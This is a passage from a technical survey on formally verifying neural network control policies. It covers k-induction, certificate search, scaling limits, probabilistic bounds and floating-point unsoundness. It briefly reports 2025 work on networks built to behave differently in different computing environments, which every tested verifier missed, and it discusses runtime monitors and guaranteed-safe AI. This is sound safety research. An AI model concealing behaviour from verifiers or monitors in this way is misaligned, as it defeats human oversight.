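| Pensieve | does not stay at the lowest resolution when downloads are fast | violated for every k from 2 to 8 |
| Pensieve | does not keep choosing higher resolutions when downloads are slow | no violation for k from 2 to 8 |
| DeepRM | does not start a job when the cluster is full | violated at k = 1 |

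*Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) reports that the whiRL papers encoded one property incorrectly and that whiRL's developers confirmed the mistake. The error affected the Aurora results. A correct verifier would not have caught it, because a verifier checks only the formula it receives.

Eliyahu and colleagues also ran whiRL during training. The Aurora properties that held at the end already held after the first training episode, and the others never held. The researchers suspect that the reward penalised some kinds of bad behaviour much more than others. If so, changing the reward would help more than training longer.

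The entries without a violation rule one out only for a limited time. For Aurora's last requirement, the search took seconds up to k = 3, minutes up to k = 6 and hours up to k = 8. At k = 9 it had not finished after 24 hours, and even a result there would have left k = 10 unresolved.

A technique called k-induction can remove this limit. It requires two proofs:

- the first k states of every run are safe;
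- any k safe states in a row lead to another safe state, wherever the sequence starts.

Together they show that every state is safe, because each new safe state extends the sequence by one. With k = 1, this is the same as showing that the set of safe states is an inductive invariant.

A larger k can help when the state contains a history. Suppose the state stores an older measurement p and a newer one q, and each step changes (p, q) to (q, 0.5q). The requirement is that p never exceeds 1, and both values start at 1 or less. With k = 1 the proof fails, because p = 0 and q = 5 is a safe state whose successor has p = 5. The system can never reach this state, but the second proof does not use that fact. With k = 2, q must have been at most 1 in the first state because the second state is also safe. The next value of p is half of that q, so it is at most 0.5 and the proof succeeds.

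The same idea works for requirements that something must eventually happen. If every sequence of k states under heavy packet loss includes a reduction in the sending rate, wherever the sequence starts, then the policy can never go through k such states in a row without slowing down. A later version of whiRL added k-induction and a partly automated search for invariants, and used them to prove properties of networking policies that earlier methods could not.

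### What a failed search means

An obvious objection is that failing to find a certificate proves nothing about the policy. This is correct, and it applies even when the search produces a counterexample to the condition. A two-variable system shows why:

x1' = 2·x2 and x2' = x1/8

Starting from (0, 1), the system moves to (2, 0) and then to (0, 0.25). The state shrinks by a factor of 4 every two steps, so the system is stable. But V = x1² + x2² rises from 1 to 4 on the first step, so a verifier would correctly reject it as a Lyapunov function. A function with a different shape, V = x1² + 16·x2², works because it falls to a quarter of its value at every step.

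Yang and colleagues found the same effect with neural policies. For the pendulum and path tracking, they took the policy and Lyapunov function trained by DITL's code and changed only the condition to be verified. The certified region grew, so the proof method had been limiting its size. For the quadrotors, the attack always found counterexamples during training with the older condition, but training with the new condition produced controllers that α,β-CROWN could verify.

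No kind of certificate removes this problem entirely, because for any kind that a computer can check, some safe loops with ReLU policies have no certificate. If every safe loop had one, a program could decide safety over unlimited time by searching for a certificate and a violation at the same time, since one of the searches would always succeed. No program can decide this for every loop.

How much this matters depends on whether the policy can still change. An engineer designing a controller can keep adjusting the policy and the certificate, and can decline to deploy any policy that has no proof. This may mean rejecting some safe policies, but the engineer doesn't need to know which ones. An auditor who has to judge an existing policy doesn't have that freedom, but can simulate the system from the states where the condition failed. A simulation that reaches an unsafe state shows that the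 policy is unsafe in the model. If none does, the auditor still doesn't know whether the policy is safe.

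## How large a policy can be verified, and what does a proof leave out?

Anyone judging a finished policy needs to know whether current tools can verify a network of its size. Developers usually publish the number of parameters (weights and biases), but the VNN-COMP results showed that this number is a poor guide to how much computation verification takes.

### Parameters and unstable neurons

According to *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), branch and bound must check K^U cases in the worst case, where U is the number of unstable neurons and K is the number of linear pieces in each neuron's activation function (2 for ReLU). This formula does not depend on the number of parameters. Making ten unstable ReLUs stable divides the worst case by 1,024.

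The network that DeepMind trained in 2015 to play Atari games from screen images has about 1.7 million parameters but only 21,632 ReLUs. Its last hidden layer has 95% of the parameters and 512 of the ReLUs. The other 21,120 ReLUs are in three convolutional layers, which need only about 78,000 parameters because they apply the same few weights at every position in the image.

Memory also depends more on neurons than on weights. α,β-CROWN stores separate slopes for the neurons in every case it is working on. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured this on a digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons, whose weights took up 1.5 MB. Peak memory was 212 MB when the verifier processed 512 cases at a time and 1,537 MB when it processed 4,096. Dividing the weights between two GPUs did not save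 any memory.

Without case splitting, weights can take up most of the memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also computed linear bounds for a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and more than a billion parameters. Dividing the network between two GPUs reduced the memory needed on each from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB. The experiment measured memory use and did not prove any property of the network. In deeper networks, the same division forced the verifier to use plain intervals for some neurons, and with six layers the output bounds became looser by up to 792.

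### The sizes side by side

The robot policies and language models now in use are far larger than anything in the closed-loop experiments. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 (2025), a model that controls humanoid robots from camera images and instructions, has about 2.2 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 (2025), a language model trained with reinforcement learning, has 671 billion.

| Network | Parameters | What tools have proved |
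|---|---|---|
| ReLU policy for the Unicycle car model | about 7,000 | reaches the goal and avoids the unsafe region over 50 steps |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | properties of one decision over wide ranges of positions and speeds |
| Vision transformers in VNN-COMP 2025 | about 70,000 each | properties of one decision near a single image |
| Camera model joined to a taxiing controller | 203,000 | one command stays close to that of a linear model |
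| CIFAR-100 image classifier | about 24 million | a property of one decision |
| Largest image classifier in VNN-COMP 2025 | 138 million | properties of one decision, some with only one pixel changing |
| GR00T N1 | 2.2 billion | none known |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | none known |

The first row is the largest Unicycle policy in the FABRIC experiments, with 1,000 ReLUs. The CIFAR-100 result comes from Vorobyov and Ilyushin. Tuned linear bounds proved the CIFAR-100 property without case splitting, so the network's size did not test the exponential part of the search.

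Much verification research still uses small networks or small images. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) tests a new branch-and-bound verifier on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For reinforcement learning, the survey by Marzari and colleagues compares tools on fully connected ReLU policies for tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft. Its tests check only whether sensor noise can change a single decision.

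Architecture also limits which policies can be verified. Manganaris and colleagues observe that many tools support only shallow or moderately deep networks with piecewise linear activations, whereas leading robot policies use transformers and diffusion models. A diffusion policy produces an action by running a network repeatedly to remove noise from a random starting point, so even a single decision resembles a closed loop.

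A language model has a similar problem on a larger scale. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and adds each token to its next input, so a 1,000-token reply is a loop with a horizon of 1,000. DeepSeek-R1 evaluates about 1.1 million smooth activations per token, excluding softmax. The inputs are also hard to describe, because prompts do not form a box. If 50 words in a prompt each have ten acceptable synonyms, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts to cover.

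### Policies that act from camera images

For a policy that receives images, the easiest property to state is that small pixel changes do not alter the action. In 2020, Huan Zhang, Hongge Chen and colleagues proved this for policies trained for robustness, on many individual frames of Atari games. The proofs covered changes to each pixel of up to 1/255 of its range, or one brightness level in an ordinary image.

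A safety requirement usually concerns the scene rather than individual pixels. "Brake if the obstacle is between 19 and 20 metres away" covers many different images, whose pixels change together as the car approaches. A box around one image, which lets each pixel vary independently, describes this set poorly. It includes many images that no distance would produce, and if the box is small, it leaves out most of the images that matter.

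Splitting the input region is impractical when a policy takes thousands of pixels as input. Verifiers can avoid this problem by placing a second network in front of the policy, trained to generate the camera image from the state. The combined network has only a few state variables as inputs, which makes splitting practical, although the verifier has to bound the neurons of both networks.

The taxiing benchmark in VNN-COMP and the emergency braking system that CLIPPER analysed both work this way. Most tools solve the whole taxiing benchmark, but it covers only single decisions. The braking system runs in closed loop, and more than a quarter of its cells are still undecided.

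These proofs cover only images the generating network produces. A real camera also records glare, dirt and objects that were absent from the training data. One remedy is to assume that each real pixel's value is within some distance of the generated value, and to prove the property for all such images. But the proof then has to handle one input per pixel again, and somebody still has to justify the assumed distance.

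### Transformer policies

The transformer proofs in the table are for image classifiers, not policies. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran branch and bound on a similar transformer with about 75,000 parameters but report no proof. They first had to repair three operations in the verifier that could not handle a changing number of cases. The transformer's weights took up 0.3 MB, but the run needed about 1 GB of memory for 78 cases.

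In their survey, Marzari and colleagues identify two obstacles to verifying transformer policies: attention and softmax are not piecewise linear, and the policy acts on a history of varying length, so verification has to account for which histories can occur. If a policy reads its last 100 observations, each with nine values, it has 900 inputs, but the dynamics rule out most combinations of them. A verifier that treats the values as independent may report a violation that no real history could cause. Their table of tools has only one entry for transformers, which covers robustness, and they do not rate it as ready for reinforcement learning.

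### Accepting a small probability of error

Sampling avoids the non-linearity because it only has to run the network. If we draw n points at random from an input region and record the largest output, then with probability at least 1 − Rⁿ, at least a fraction R of the region gives outputs no larger than the largest output recorded. For R = 0.999 and a probability of 99%, 4,603 samples are enough. This number does not depend on how many neurons or input variables the network has.

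This guarantee allows 0.1% of the region to be unsafe. When we added a third neuron to the two-neuron network, the violations filled only one part in 80,000 of the square, far less than 0.1%. Reducing the allowed fraction to one part in 80,000 takes about 368,000 samples, and there is still a 1% chance that they all miss the unsafe triangle.

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, combine sampling with bound propagation. Their method, PT-LiRPA, works as follows:

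1. Run the network on random inputs and record the smallest and largest pre-activation of each neuron.
2. Widen each range by a margin, in case the samples missed the true extremes.
3. Use these ranges as l and u, draw the usual linear bounds, and propagate them to the output.

The sampled ranges are often narrower than the ones a sound verifier can prove, so fewer neurons are unstable and the linear bounds fit more closely. In a small worked example where the true minimum output is −33, CROWN gives a lower bound of −42 and PT-LiRPA gives −34.9.

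The margin in step 2 depends on the gap between the two most extreme samples and on p, the accepted chance of error at each end of a range. Each range is then correct with probability at least 1 − 2p, and all the ranges in a network with m neurons are correct with probability at least 1 − 2mp. If they are all correct, the final bound holds for every input in the region.

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli compared the largest pixel change that each method could certify on image classifiers, using ten images per network and a stated confidence of at least 99%. PT-LiRPA certified changes 1.6 to 3.62 times as large as CROWN did. On one network, it also certified changes at least 1.5 times as large as newer methods did, including α-CROWN and β-CROWN. The sampling took less than a second in total.

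However, PT-LiRPA can report a false property as proved. In the network with the third neuron, 10,000 samples would usually miss the small triangle where that neuron is on. Without a margin, the verifier would then treat the neuron as always off and could certify the false limit of 2.5.

How much protection the margin gives is less certain than the formula suggests. For 1,000 neurons, an overall confidence of 99% requires p = 0.000005. In the experiments that measured the margins, the team set p to 0.01 and described this as 99% confidence in the final result, but 1 − 2mp would then be −19, which guarantees nothing. With the same samples, the smaller p would make the margins about 2,000 times wider. (The experiments on certified pixel changes do state the correct condition, 1 − 2mp ≥ 0.99.)

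The theory behind the margin also assumes that extreme samples follow a certain type of distribution. The paper justifies this assumption for smooth networks. For ReLU networks, it proposes splitting every ReLU first, which brings back the exponential number of cases.

Probabilistic methods can also map a policy's unsafe inputs. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to do this for a network that gives vertical collision-avoidance advice. A probabilistic method found 90.5% of the unsafe set in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. But PREMAP, a method based on linear bounds, found 90.8% in 12.8 seconds without error, so most of the time could be saved without giving up soundness.

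Another option is to keep the proofs sound and use probability only to combine them. Dong and colleagues compute reachable sets for small groups of starting states of their underwater vehicle, then weight each result by how likely the vehicle is to start there, which gives an estimated probability of a crash per mission. Unlike uniform sampling, this gives a rare unsafe state more weight if the vehicle often starts near it. The estimate's accuracy depends on the data on where missions start.

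### What a sound proof still assumes

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds its results, so the order of operations can change the answer. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, so it calculates 1,000 + 4 − 1,000 as 0. If it subtracts first, it gets 4. The order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

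*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used floating-point errors to show that two verifiers were unsound. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that even a verifier that handles its own rounding correctly may fail to bound the deployed network's output. They also tested eight verifiers on networks they had built to behave differently in different computing environments, and every verifier missed some of the hidden behaviour.

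This result matters most when the auditor does not trust the supplier of the network. An ordinary trained policy has no hidden mechanism of this kind, and a proof with a comfortable margin will probably still hold despite rounding errors in a single decision. A loop can be more sensitive to these errors. In the tent map, each step doubles small differences, so a rounding error of one part in 16 million can grow to the size of the whole range in 24 steps.

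Szász and colleagues expect that a solution will need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, and they do not offer a verifier that solves the problem. If the order of operations and the rounding rules are fixed and known, bound propagation that follows them exactly is sound for the deployed network too.

A closed-loop proof also assumes that its model of the dynamics is correct. The previous section proved that the loop x' = 0.5x + w stays between −1 and 1, assuming that w stays between −0.5 and 0.5. If a gust of wind raises w to 0.6, the state can move from 1 to 1.1. The proof is still mathematically valid, but it no longer applies to the machine. Allowing larger disturbances covers more modelling errors but also enlarges the reachable sets, which may make the property impossible to prove.

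The specification can also be wrong. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must always return periodically to its charging station, a requirement it can satisfy by never leaving. Adding a second objective, such as collecting objects, rules out that solution, but someone has to notice the problem first. They also point out that complete and correct specifications become harder to write as systems become harder to model. Researchers have tried to infer specifications from recorded behaviour, but a finite recording cannot show what should happen forever.

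### The dispute over guarantees for advanced AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, argues that formal guarantees should be a goal for advanced AI despite these difficulties. They propose combining a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

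Under the proposal, the AI could produce a plan or a small controller together with a proof that it is safe, and a simple program could check the proof. This would not require analysing every neuron of a very large network. Finding the proof may be hard, but the AI can do that work, and its users can reject any plan without one. Dalrymple has also led Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency that develops this idea for areas such as power grids, where engineers already have mathematical models.

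Andrew Dickson disputes the usefulness of formal guarantees in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs can at best cover rough approximations of the physical world over short periods, and that the most serious threats from AI are too complex to model well enough. If he is right, a faster verifier would not help much, because the weak points are the world model and the specification.

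One answer is that a world model only has to include everything that could happen, as the range for w does in the example above, rather than predict exactly what will happen. This works if the range is wide enough to cover what actually happens and narrow enough to prove something useful. Engineers may be able to find such a range for a power grid, but nobody knows how to write one down for the behavior of millions of people advised by a language model.

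Checking a policy's actions as it runs also reduces what has to be proved in advance. Manganaris and colleagues describe monitors that stop a robot when they detect an error, and researchers have used these monitors on real robots with one and two arms. But stopping does not help a car that is already too close to an obstacle to brake in time. To guarantee safety, a monitor must therefore intervene while a safe response still exists, and proving that it does is another closed-loop problem. The monitor and its backup controller can be much smaller than the policy they supervise, but they still need a reliable model of the machine.
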